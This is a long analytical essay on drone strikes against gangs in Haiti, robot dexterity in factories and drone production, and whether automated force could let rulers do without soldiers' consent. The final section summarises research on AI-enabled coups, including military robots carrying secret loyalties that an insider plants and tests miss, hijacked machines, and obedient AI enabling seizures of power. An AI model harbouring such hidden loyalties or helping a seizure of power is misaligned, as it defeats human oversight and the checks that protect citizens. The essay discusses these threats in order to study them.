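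The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN's political office in the country, counts 1,149 people killed in operations against gangs between January and March 2026. Ground operations killed 626 of them, which leaves 523 killed by drones. This count overlaps the earlier one by three weeks, so drones had probably killed around 1,500 people by the end of March.

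### Bystanders

On 20 September 2025, a gang leader known as Djouma was about to give presents to children at a recreation complex in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood to celebrate his birthday when a drone exploded nearby. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people who were not gang members, including nine children aged 3 to 12. A live video feed lets an operator see who is in the street, but someone still has to decide not to attack.

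Human Rights Watch counted at least 60 bystanders among the 1,243 dead, or about 5 percent. In BINUH's figures for early 2026, residents made up 8 percent of the casualties from drones (41 of 523) and 25 percent of those from ground operations (155 of 626). By this measure, drone strikes were more selective than police with rifles, whose stray bullets hit people in their homes.

These percentages depend on who counts as a gang member. Outsiders can rarely enter the districts to check, and a young man killed on a gang's street may have been a gunman, an errand boy or a neighbour. Relatives of the dead and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. The gangs have a reason to exaggerate, but the official counts are minimums, and the true numbers could be much higher.

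BINUH's quarterly counts of residents hurt by the drones fell sharply after March 2026. HaitiLibre's *Nearly 6,000 dead and 3,000 injured by 2025 due to insecurity* gives the count below for late 2025, and Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026) gives the one for summer 2026. The other counts come from BINUH's *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital*, its quarterly report and a later release.

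| Quarter | Residents killed or injured by explosive drones |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | At least 39 |
| October–December 2025 | At least 32, including victims of helicopters |
| January–March 2026 | At least 69 |
| April–June 2026 | 9 |
| July–September 2026 | At least 14, apparently all residents |

Il Post reports that the strikes slowed because gangs had abandoned some central districts that had been targeted most often, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that operators became more careful.

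Human Rights Watch considers many of the strikes unlawful killings. Police may deliberately kill only when they cannot otherwise protect somebody's life, and the videos Human Rights Watch examined show drones attacking people who were not threatening anyone at the time. When BINUH reported on early 2026, it had received no indication that the authorities had opened an inquiry into any of the deaths.

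### Did the gangs lose territory?

In early 2026 the gangs did withdraw from Bel Air, Solino and several other districts of the capital, and most members of two gangs left the Lower Delmas area. BINUH recorded far fewer gang killings in the districts they left. A maternity ward, some schools and several street markets reopened. BINUH credits the security forces' operations in general, which combined police on the ground with drones, so it is not known how much the drones achieved by themselves.

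After a year of drone strikes, the gangs still controlled about 90 percent of Port-au-Prince, according to The Republic (2026). Da Rin told RTVE that the drones had put the gangs on the defensive and spread terror in their ranks, but had not regained territory. Many of the men who left Lower Delmas moved in with allies elsewhere in the capital.

Some gang members returned to Bel Air and La Saline between July and September, Radio Télévision Caraibes reports. In the same months, gangs killed at least 105 residents in two attacks on Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital. BINUH's percentages imply that gangs killed or injured about 640 people in the first quarter of 2026 and at least 730 in the third. The UN human rights office's spokeswoman said in November that the gangs had grown stronger and recruited more members since the various foreign troops arrived, according to Diario Libre's *ONU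 documenta 4,595 muertos por violencia de bandas en Haití* (2026).

Martissant comes closest to a test of drones without troops. This district on the capital's southern edge controls the main road to the south and west, and gangs had held it since 2021. Drones were already frightening residents by early 2026, and on 11 March one fell into a yard and seriously injured two girls, aged seven and nine. The gangs and their roadblocks remained. On 19 November police launched the first significant ground operation there in five years, according to El Nuevo Día's *Haití lanza operativo para expulsar a pandillas de corredor crucial* (2026). They used drones and about a dozen armoured vehicles, and said they had killed 54 suspected gang members in two days without losing an officer. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found no independent count of the deaths, and the police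 did not say which parts of the district they had retaken.

By then El Salvador had sent about 2,500 troops to support the government, after four of its military technicians disappeared in October. At the start of December a joint force of Haitian police, Salvadorans and Vectus contractors attacked neighbouring Carrefour, and officials announced that the force had recaptured a power plant and the Coast Guard headquarters (ABC News, *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate*, 2026). It was too early to tell whether these gains would last.

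The sequence of events suggests that troops were the explanation rather than drones, but it doesn't prove it. Twenty months of strikes may have weakened the gangs enough for the ground forces to get in. Le Nouvelliste's *Les gangs vont-ils perdre des territoires conquis ?* (2026) cites several sources who say that gang leaders fear drones more than the plague. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture a mountain post near Kenscoff, from which they can watch people heading for the capital. The police then had to stay there to use the post.

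### How far the fear spread

Both campaigns frightened far more people than they hit. Da Rin says the drones in Haiti scared almost three million people in gang-controlled areas. That is about 15,000 for each Vectus contractor, including any support staff. A shopkeeper in Martissant told Human Rights Watch, "I live with this fear, this anxiety, all the time." On 4 October 2025, mourners at a funeral for eight people killed in a strike started running, apparently because someone had mistaken a bird for a drone, according to a photo caption in NewsOne.

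Few operators were needed, partly because people can't tell whether a drone overhead is armed or looking for them, so one flight frightens everybody who hears it. Videos of earlier attacks spread the fear to people who have never been near one. Rumours about the SM-70, a mine mounted on East Germany's border fence, had a similar effect, but the mine could frighten only people who approached the fence.

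The ratio of 15,000 to one exaggerates the drones' power in one respect, because the three million also fear other things, including the gangs and stray police bullets, and nobody has measured how frightened they are. Residents of Kherson likewise can't easily separate their fear of drones from their fear of shells. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a few hundred people can terrorise a large city with small drones.

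### Fear and obedience

If the commission is right that Russia wanted to empty the riverbank, frightened residents could easily comply by leaving. No Russian had to order them to go or check that they had gone, because anyone who moved far enough away was out of range. Radar crews facing a Harpy can likewise comply just by switching off their radar.

Even so, tens of thousands of people stayed in Kherson. Fear did not make them surrender the city, and Ukrainian officials continued to run it. Russia's drones could make a street too dangerous to walk down, but they did not enable Russia to collect taxes or appoint a mayor there.

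In Haiti, drones seem to have been better at stopping gangs from expanding than at making them disarm or disband, which the government also needed. BINUH attributes the gangs' failure to take new districts of the capital in early 2026 partly to the security operations. But most gangs responded by moving away, hiding or taking revenge. Gang members can't surrender to a drone, so those who want to give up have to find a police officer who will take them in alive. In Carrefour, by the National Police's own account, nobody had worked at the police station for more than three years.

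Residents of gang districts face threats from both government drones and gangs, and the gangs usually target individuals more precisely. Gang members stop people in the street, question them and search their phones. In Delmas, they killed at least nine people in early 2026 whom they accused of informing for the police. Residents may fear the drones just as much, but obeying the government doesn't reliably protect them from drones and may get them killed by the gang. To change residents' behaviour, the state would have to put people on the street who could protect them.

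The people closest to the recent operations also worry about this. The clergyman doubts that the soldiers and police have enough people to stay in the districts they have taken. Antilla Martinique's *Haïti : les soldats salvadoriens passent à l’offensive contre les gangs* (2026) reports that residents have begun returning to wrecked homes and shops around the Salomon market, but notes that other forces had already cleared some of these areas and that keeping the gangs out will be the harder task.

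The drones also still need people to prepare them by hand. This delicate work has killed at least five people on the government's side in Haiti. In August 2025, a drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two Haitian officers, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2026). Three Salvadoran soldiers died in November 2026 while handling another.

### Arrests

Drones cannot arrest anybody, which matters in Haiti because about half of all gang members are children, many of whom the gangs forced to join. From above, a 14-year-old carrying ammunition under threat looks much like one who volunteered. Police can search a boy like this, ask his age and take him away from the gang. On 2 December 2026, the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force said it had arrested 40 suspected gang members north of the airport and handed a minor over to child protection officials.

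Sending people instead of machines does not guarantee restraint. Security forces killed at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 in gunfights at Gressier in August, after a gang had forced them to fight. BINUH also recorded 44 cases between July and September in which police officers allegedly executed people or tried to.

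## Robot hands and drone factories in 2026

Drones can't handcuff people or build more drones, because both jobs take hands. The best place to look for machines with hands is a factory, where engineers have installed robot arms since the Unimate in 1961. By the end of 2025, about five million industrial robots were at work, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year.

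| | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | More than 600,000 | +11% |

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), which represents the robot industry, reported in November that South Korea has the most robots for the size of its workforce, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. That is still about nine employees for each robot. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. The federation expects 806,000 installations a year by 2029.

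In China, electronics makers installed the most robots in 2025 (96,400), ahead of carmakers (78,900) and metal and machinery firms (78,700), according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers still lead in the United States, with 13,500 of roughly 38,000 robots, according to a preliminary count in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

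Most of these machines repeat programmed movements, as the welding robots of the 1980s did. For that reason, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, leaves them out of its survey of autonomous robots. The number of robots in a country is therefore a poor measure of how well robots can use their hands.

### Soldering motor cables in Pohang

One of the most informative recent trials took place in a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. Machines there already wound the coils and did the welding, but a skilled worker still pushed three soft power cables into holes in a circuit board and soldered them. The cables fit with only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare, and no two bend exactly alike. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe giving this job to a two-armed robot.

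They used ordinary programmed movements for the predictable parts of the job and trained neural networks for the rest, with less than 20 minutes of recorded examples per task. The networks took input from colour cameras. A force sensor under the motor detected when a cable had jammed, which the cameras could not show clearly enough. The robot then pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again.

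In 5 hours and 10 minutes the robot finished 108 motors and attached 322 of the 324 cables properly. In both failures the software registered the cable as in place too early, so the robot did not try again. The paper's success rate of 99.4 percent is per cable, and the rate per motor is 98 or 99 percent, depending on whether the two bad cables were in the same one.

The robot took 159 seconds per motor and an experienced worker took 141. Kim and colleagues project that the robot would overtake the worker after about an hour, because Korean workers get a ten-minute break every hour. But that projection leaves out the robot's pauses when people came close. Over the whole run of 108 motors, the robot averaged 172 seconds each, compared with 169 for a worker with breaks, so the two are about level.

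A person still had to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. But soldering had taken up about half of this worker's time, and he could now spend much of that time testing motors. All the authors work for Neuromeka, which makes the robot and runs the factory, and five hours is less than one shift. Still, they report failures, human help and a comparison with real workers, which robot makers' videos often leave out.

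### Other robots at work

Rivière and Denain collect the results below. Most come from the companies that built or used the robots.

| Task | Where and how long | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and stowing goods (Amazon's Vulcan) | Working warehouses | Over 99%, going by interviews with roboticists | Close to a person's |
| Folding towels (DYNA) | Three months, for ten commercial clients | 99% passed the quality check | About 60% of a person's, measured on napkins |
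| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | A battery maker's own production | 99%, the company claims | Equal to a person's, the company claims |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | One-hour demonstration | Over 95% | About a quarter of a person's |

CATL's claim would be the most impressive of these if outsiders confirmed it, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. In another test, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector successfully every time but took 27 seconds for each. Nobody had yet tried having a robot connect all the cables inside a cramped computer case. Robots are even further from assembling furniture. In the closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found, a robot positioned the planks and a person put in the screws.

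Humanoid robots have begun to work in car plants. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that a robot from the American company Figure ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, about as long as a full-time employee works in seven months. The running time doesn't show how often people had to help. Figure has said that the robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. This is useful work, but the parts are stiff and arrive in a known place.

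A robot can inspect a product without handling it, because it only has to point a camera in the right direction. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that in a kitchen appliance factory, a robot arm with a camera cut the time needed to check each unit from 82 seconds to 61.

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling things. They already deliver food in several cities and inspect undersea pipelines. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass, and that it has no contact forces to manage while travelling. Hitting a parked vehicle differs from plugging in a cable connector in the same way. Their explanation is good independent support for the claim that hitting a target takes less skill than making things, because they were writing about deliveries and warehouses rather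 than weapons.

### Touch, wear and mistakes

Roboticist Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two films of a woman lighting a match. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. No robot hand has anything close to the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, about 1,000 of which are at the tip of each finger.

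Robot fingers also wear out or break. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most robots therefore still use suction cups or two parallel jaws much like those of the 1960s. These work well for boxes but poorly for jobs that require the fingertips to slide against each other, such as opening a thin plastic bag.

Soft parts shift when a robot touches them, and they can be hard to measure even before that. Kim and colleagues found that depth cameras gave unreliable measurements of thin or shiny things like cables and solder pads.

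*Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots while they work, reports an experiment on recovery from mistakes, in which an operator watched every attempt and could take over when a robot failed. Together, the robots and the operator completed 98 percent of 1,009 attempts at three tasks, including threading a nut. The operator could not correct some mistakes, such as knocking an object off the table. The robots had low success rates at first, so much of the combined success depended on the operator, although he generally had to do less as they learned. A factory saves little labour if every robot has its own supervisor. The experiment did not test whether one person could supervise ten robots, which could save a lot.

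### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids largely on video of people using their hands. They hope to repeat what happened with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where programs that learned from huge amounts of data beat programs that experts had written by hand.

Brooks thinks they have misunderstood those successes. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech programs, for example, work on sound split into frequency bands, a technique that builds on decades of telephone engineering. Nobody has comparable ways to record, transmit and replay touch. A video of somebody tightening a screw shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when they feel the screw grip.

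Brooks also doubts that the robots are learning the right thing. Current methods mostly train a robot to turn its current sensor readings into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has sold thousands of robots to factories and has more experience of this than almost anyone, but he also runs a company whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for investors' money.

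Among the objections readers posted under the essay, one mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what a factory job requires. Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once said language models could never master words without experiencing the things they refer to. The comparison is fair, but the same reader conceded that the internet is full of text and has nothing similar for hands. Brooks also narrowed his claim in his replies, saying that he objected to learning from ordinary cameras alone, not to using other sensors.

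The best-known experimental result since then is *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published three months later by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot software. It does not mention Brooks, but it tests robots on household challenges set by Benjie Holson, who works with him. The robots unlocked a door with a key, washed a greasy pan and made a peanut butter sandwich. On average they succeeded in 52 percent of attempts, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks.

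The company explains Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data. People don't post instructions for moving their arms while washing a pan, so a model can't learn this from the web. Data from robots that have practised many other tasks can fill the gap. To test this, the company trained a second model on the same household tasks but without the earlier robot data. That model failed at every task and got 9 percent of the way through on average, compared with 72 percent for the model trained with the data.

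Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, and according to its headline, robots beat his test in months. The headline overstates the result, since nearly half the attempts failed. Physical Intelligence's robot could not hang up an inside-out shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it peeled an orange only with a tool that Holson's rules forbid. Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, found that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Physical Intelligence probably did better partly because it trained for each task separately.

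These results show that cameras and simple grippers can do more than Brooks's essay suggests. They don't refute him, because he was writing about robots that could do any manual job as well as a human worker, and a robot that opens a door half the time doesn't meet that standard. The Pohang trial partly supports both sides, because cameras guided nearly all of the work but the robot needed a force sensor to notice a jam.

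The dispute also matters less to a factory than to a company selling humanoid robots. A soldering robot needs one skill, and its owner can put the force sensor wherever it helps. Automating weapons production therefore depends on whether robots can do the particular jobs in a drone factory.

### From magnets to a finished drone

A small attack drone is built from parts from many suppliers, often Chinese ones. The German defence specialist Andreas Urbanski, as summarised by Vision of Humanity, writes that China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors. Ukraine's security council says the country has localised component production, but a motor from a Ukrainian workshop can still contain Chinese magnets.

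Machines do much of the early work, such as placing chips on circuit boards and cutting frames from carbon fibre sheets. Most of the handwork comes at the end, when workers fix the motors, camera and radio to the frame, solder wires and plug in cables. Somebody then checks the electronics and takes the drone on a short test flight. The army usually receives the drone without an explosive charge, which a crew member fits near the front line.

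Some of this is much like what the robot did in Pohang. A drone with four rotors usually has four motors with three wires each, so it needs twelve joints, which would take the robot eleven and a half minutes at its average speed. Making these joints for seven million drones a year would take about 220 such robots working 6,000 hours each, far fewer than the 354,000 robots that China installed in 2025. If the robot failed as often as it did with motor cables, about one drone in fourteen would have a bad joint that somebody had to find and repair. However, Kim and colleagues did not try their robot on drones, and Rivière and Denain warn that a robot trained for one task often can't do a similar one.

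Ukrainian manufacturers have good reasons to keep using people. More than 160 companies in Ukraine make FPV drones, from large factories to small teams, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). At seven million drones a year, each company makes at most 120 a day on average. Designs also change often. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. A production line built around one model could be out of date before it had paid for itself. More adaptable robots would help most in small workshops, which can't justify a custom line.

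Drone makers and governments publish few consistent figures on how automated their factories are. China's factories are probably the most automated, since its big consumer brands build long runs of the same model and can buy robots domestically. Russia's plant at Yelabuga, which makes Geran long-range drones, has recruited teenage students and young women from Africa. This suggests that its managers need many workers and can train them quickly.

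The United States is still building its drone industry. Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom*, which draws on a Reuters interview, describes a 1.1-billion-dollar Pentagon programme to buy just under 200,000 small attack drones by February 2027. If all the money went on drones, each would cost about 5,500 dollars, many times the price of a typical Ukrainian FPV drone. Rules updated in July bar Chinese motors and battery packs. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, admitted that the "vast majority" of the drones bought earlier probably had Chinese motors.

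### How many drones?

Estimates of output differ widely because officials mix up plans, capacity, purchases and actual production. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* quotes President Zelensky as saying in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year, but also describes that figure as capacity. In October, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported that deliveries to the ministry, not production, had risen to nearly 3.7 times the previous year's level. That would be an increase of nearly 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the title.

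TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* cites lower estimates from independent analysts. Both available figures for Russia come from Ukraine. Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* cites a defence ministry account of Russian plans, and TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites an intelligence estimate.

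| Country and source | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, independent analysts | About 4 million | 5–6 million | Flying and naval drones |
| Ukraine, Vision of Humanity | Nearly 5 million | – | Drones |
| Ukraine, Forsal.pl | – | Up to 7 million | Planned FPV drones |
| Ukraine, a serviceman quoted by UA.News | – | 8–9 million | Planned FPV drones |
| Russia, Ukraine's defence ministry | About 4 million | Over 7 million | FPV drones; the 2026 figure is a plan |
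| Russia, Ukrainian intelligence | – | 1.2–1.8 million a year | Drones |
| China, TechRadar | – | About 2 million a year | Mostly civilian drones |

The analysts' figure for Ukraine seems the most reliable, since it fits the 500,000 FPV drones a month an American official expected. The lower figure for Russia is hard to believe for 2026, because Russia would use 3.5 million drones in a year at the daily rate a Ukrainian spokesman gave for the front in October.

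### If people build the weapons

This industry is the basis of the most serious objection to the claim that force could be automated before the factory. A government that replaces its soldiers with drones still needs people to build and maintain them. The essayist James Kingston (2025) similarly writes that political power comes not only from the barrel of a gun but also from "the capacity to make that gun". He fears that workers will lose their power to halt production if "dark factories", which are automated enough to run with the lights off, spread from China.

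Whether a government could get round the problem by building a stockpile depends on whom it is fighting. At Russia's October rate, a million drones would last about fifteen weeks. They would last far longer against civilians. The five crews in the earlier illustration of Kherson would together fly 25 missions a day, so 100,000 drones would last eleven years even if every flight used one. By then many of the batteries would have failed, and people might well have learned to jam the radios. A stockpile can still outlast a strike, because few strikers can go without wages for a year.

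Importing drones frees a government from its own workers more completely than making them at home. Haiti's task force, for example, did not have to wait for a Haitian drone industry. But the buyer depends on foreign suppliers and their governments, and China has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. The Pentagon is paying for American production largely to escape this kind of dependence. A ruler might still accept it if he fears his own citizens more than the Chinese government.

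Simpler designs would reduce the labour per drone and make the work easier for robots. For the robot in the earlier calculation, which succeeds at 99 percent of steps, cutting the job from 50 steps to 20 would raise the share of drones finished without an error from 61 to about 82 percent. The war in Ukraine has mostly pushed designers towards more complex drones, with guidance computers, fibre-optic spools and jet engines. A government using drones against people with no jammers or interceptors could leave out all of these parts.

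The best reply is that the workforce may be small. Suppose assembling and testing an FPV drone takes three hours of labour. Making seven million in a year would then take about 12,000 full-time workers. Three hours is a guess, but the drone's price sets a rough limit. If assembly wages are at most a fifth of a 500-dollar price and a worker costs 5 dollars an hour, assembly takes no more than 20 hours. At 20 hours per drone, the work would take about 78,000 people. Russia reportedly planned to make seven million FPV drones in 2026 and wanted 165,500 soldiers in its drone forces by the end of that year, according to Portal Obronny. On these assumptions, assembling the drones takes fewer people than operating them.

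These figures leave out everyone who makes the magnets, chips, batteries and explosives. Many of them work abroad or in industries that mostly serve civilians, so they may not know their products will end up in weapons. If managers can train replacements quickly, as Yelabuga's recruitment of students suggests, a strike by drone assemblers would also be easier to break than a mutiny.

The objection is therefore strongest in a long war against a capable enemy, which uses up millions of drones and keeps forcing designers to change them. It is weaker for a government that wants to frighten its own population, because such a government needs far fewer drones and can stick to one design. It would also need robots to master only a few jobs in one kind of factory, and soldering motor wires may be among the first. Somebody would still have to load the robots every quarter of an hour, as in Pohang,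 and fix them when they broke.

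## Whether rulers could do without soldiers

A government with all the drones it needs still has to find people willing to use them. Rulers have fallen because their soldiers refused to fire, and several writers think machines could remove that danger.

### Guns and robot armies

The blogger and economist Noah Smith made an early version of the argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (Quartz, 2013 or 2014). In his account, noblemen who had trained all their lives to fight on horseback dominated the battlefields of 1400. Then farmers with guns and two weeks' training began shooting them off their horses. Rulers came to depend less on a few expert warriors and more on motivating large numbers of ordinary men. Smith calls this "People Power". He accepts that it often produced tyranny, but argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to stay in power.

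Smith thinks People Power would end on the day robot armies became more cost-effective than infantry. A few "Robot Lords" could then do as they liked, whatever everyone else thought. He compares them to the governments of Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, which live off natural resources and spend heavily on preventing revolt. He doubts that welfare payments would save people who had lost their jobs to robots, because somebody would have to tax the Robot Lords to fund the payments.

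The historical argument is weaker than the economic one. Kings commanded armies with guns for centuries before most of their subjects could vote. Smith says only that the gun "might have been" what freed people, and he also mentions the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship.

Smith returned to the subject in 2025 on his blog, Noahpinion, and declared his prediction "utterly vindicated" by the war in Ukraine. The war supports his forecast that drones would dominate the battlefield, but it hardly tests his forecast about armies without people, since he acknowledges that human pilots still fly the drones. The essay doesn't mention the Robot Lords, and Smith now worries instead about whether America can reorganise itself for a kind of war that needs more capital and knowledge and less labour, as he thinks China is already doing.

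In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (May 2026), Smith doesn't withdraw his older argument about tyranny at home, but he worries mainly that China could build more drones than all other countries combined. He also writes that armies still need people to hold territory, even if those people spend months hiding in dugouts.

### Machines that would not refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses more on obedience than on cost. Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so hardly anyone attempts a coup there. If machines did the fighting and obeyed one person, that person would not need supporters.

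A head of state could get such machines openly. He is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to insist that military robots follow his orders. If the designers tell the robots to obey both him and the law without specifying which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Someone at an AI company could also build in a secret loyalty that the army's tests don't detect, or hackers could take over machines that the army already uses.

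To prevent a coup, a robot soldier would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is legal. Davidson and his colleagues doubt that armies will want robots that do this. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to its operators, and officials may be reluctant to let software decide who is right in a constitutional crisis. An army could therefore choose obedient machines for sensible reasons and still make a coup easier.

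The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber attack and other skills useful for seizing power. This AI could also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they describe depend on AI far more advanced than any at the time, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

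Current drones fall well short of this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone-software company The Fourth Law, told Smith that a soldier can now mark an area on a smartphone and send a drone to find the enemy there, bomb them and fly back. Even if the drone works as well as he says, it can only bomb people. Software may meet the paper's standard for planning and hacking well before any robot can search a ministry.

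However, a coup might not require a fully automated army. Forethought points out that a few battalions, each with several hundred to perhaps a thousand soldiers, have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. But those soldiers usually have to occupy buildings, arrest ministers and guard the television station, and a drone can't do any of that.

### An argument in four steps

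Smith and Forethought both imagine robots that can do factory work as well as fight. Someone who expects machines to take over force first needs a different argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Using force takes little dexterity.
2. So a ruler needs few people to use it.
3. So it stops mattering if most soldiers refuse his orders.
4. So citizens lose their leverage over him, even while factories still need them.

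The claim that force needs little dexterity holds for killing people and largely for threatening them, but not for controlling them. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, illustrates the difference with a mugging. A mugger can demand money, or knock the victim out and go through his pockets. An armed drone with a loudspeaker could do the first, but the second takes hands. A ruler who had only such drones might have to kill opponents he would rather lock up and question.

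Force that takes little dexterity can still take many people. Pressing a Reaper drone's trigger takes no manual skill, yet one patrol needed around 200 staff. The drone crews that terrorised Kherson were probably few, but they relied on other soldiers to hold the riverbank.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that wars between machines will still consume large numbers of people. It collects forecasts that now look wrong, including a 2017 prediction by the British intelligence analyst John Bassett that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. The military had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024. Comparing the numbers of robots and soldiers may be the wrong test of whether one can replace the other, since Ukraine makes several times more drones in a year than it has soldiers and is still desperate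 for infantry.

The essay's main precedent is the 1950s, when President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army. By 1961 his successor saw that these weapons neither deterred small wars nor helped to win them. General Matthew Ridgway had warned against doing things the "cheap and easy way". The essay also notes that Russia invaded Ukraine with about 150,000 troops. In 1968 the Soviet Union had used four times as many to subdue Czechoslovakia, a country about a fifth of the size, or about twenty times as many relative to the country's size.

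Much of this applies to a ruler who wants to occupy a hostile country. But the essay is about wars for survival between sides with similar technology, in which each side keeps escalating until it needs masses of people. Protesting citizens have no drone factories and can't escalate that way, so a ruler might need far fewer people to suppress them.

### Why the machines need institutions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) gives a different reason to expect people to remain necessary. A machine that replaces one job usually creates others. Cars could replace horses only once people had built roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Commercial AI similarly depends on plentiful data, many chances to practise and laws that companies obey, but war is rare and confusing, and the enemy follows no rules.

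Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project for shooting down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. Other military software became reliable because people kept fixing it. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

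A coup by machines would have the same problem, because it would happen once, within hours, against opponents who had never taken part in a rehearsal. If the software mistook loyal troops for rebels, the coup would be over before anyone could fix the error.

Everyday repression is better suited to automation. Police watch the same streets and the same phones every day, and technicians can correct the software after each mistake. Lindsay expects military AI to be used more in settings with strong institutions. If he is right, a stable dictatorship might find it easier to automate surveillance of its own citizens than a war. It would need analysts, clerks and technicians, who could also refuse orders, but AI may replace office workers like these first.

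### How many soldiers have to refuse?

Davidson and his colleagues say that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. The check works only if enough people refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The government replaced him, and in June the army shot its way into the city centre. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the units meant to storm the Russian parliament did not attack, and the coup collapsed after three days.

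Drones can weaken soldiers' power to stop a ruler by refusing orders, long before drones work without people. Suppose one soldier in ten would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler with an army of 100,000 would then have 10,000 willing soldiers. If he needed 50,000 riflemen to control the streets, the refusals would stop him. If he needed only 2,000 people to fly and maintain drones, he would have more than enough, provided he could tell which soldiers were willing.

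Shorter training makes pilots who refuse orders easier to replace, and a ruler can also hire foreigners, as Haiti's government did. Protesters have sometimes won soldiers over by talking to them in the street, but they can't talk to a pilot in a cellar across town.

However, the other 90,000 soldiers in the example still have weapons, including drones of their own. The ruler needs them to at least stay in their barracks. He also depends more on each person in his small force, since one disloyal mechanic could ground many aircraft. Refusal would matter less than it does now, but it would still matter until machines had replaced most of the rest of the army.

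### Being needed and being feared

In his Quartz essay, Smith writes that people worry about the day the richest 1 percent no longer need everyone else, but that the day they no longer fear everyone else is scarier. He expected robots to bring both. If machines take over the use of force before they take over production, rulers will still need the public's labor when they no longer have to fear the public.

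Davidson and his colleagues expect strikes to fail after an AI-enabled coup because AI workers would replace the strikers. Until machines can do the strikers' jobs, the ruler has to bargain with the strikers or threaten them.

Threats work best when the work is easy to check. A guard can see whether a man is digging a ditch, but he can't easily see whether an assembler has seated every connector or an engineer is really trying. Skilled workers would therefore keep more leverage than unskilled ones. Citizens would have the least leverage where the government's money comes from a few oil wells, as in Smith's comparison. Workers in the weapons factories might not have much leverage either, because assembling drones may take fairly few people who are easy to replace.

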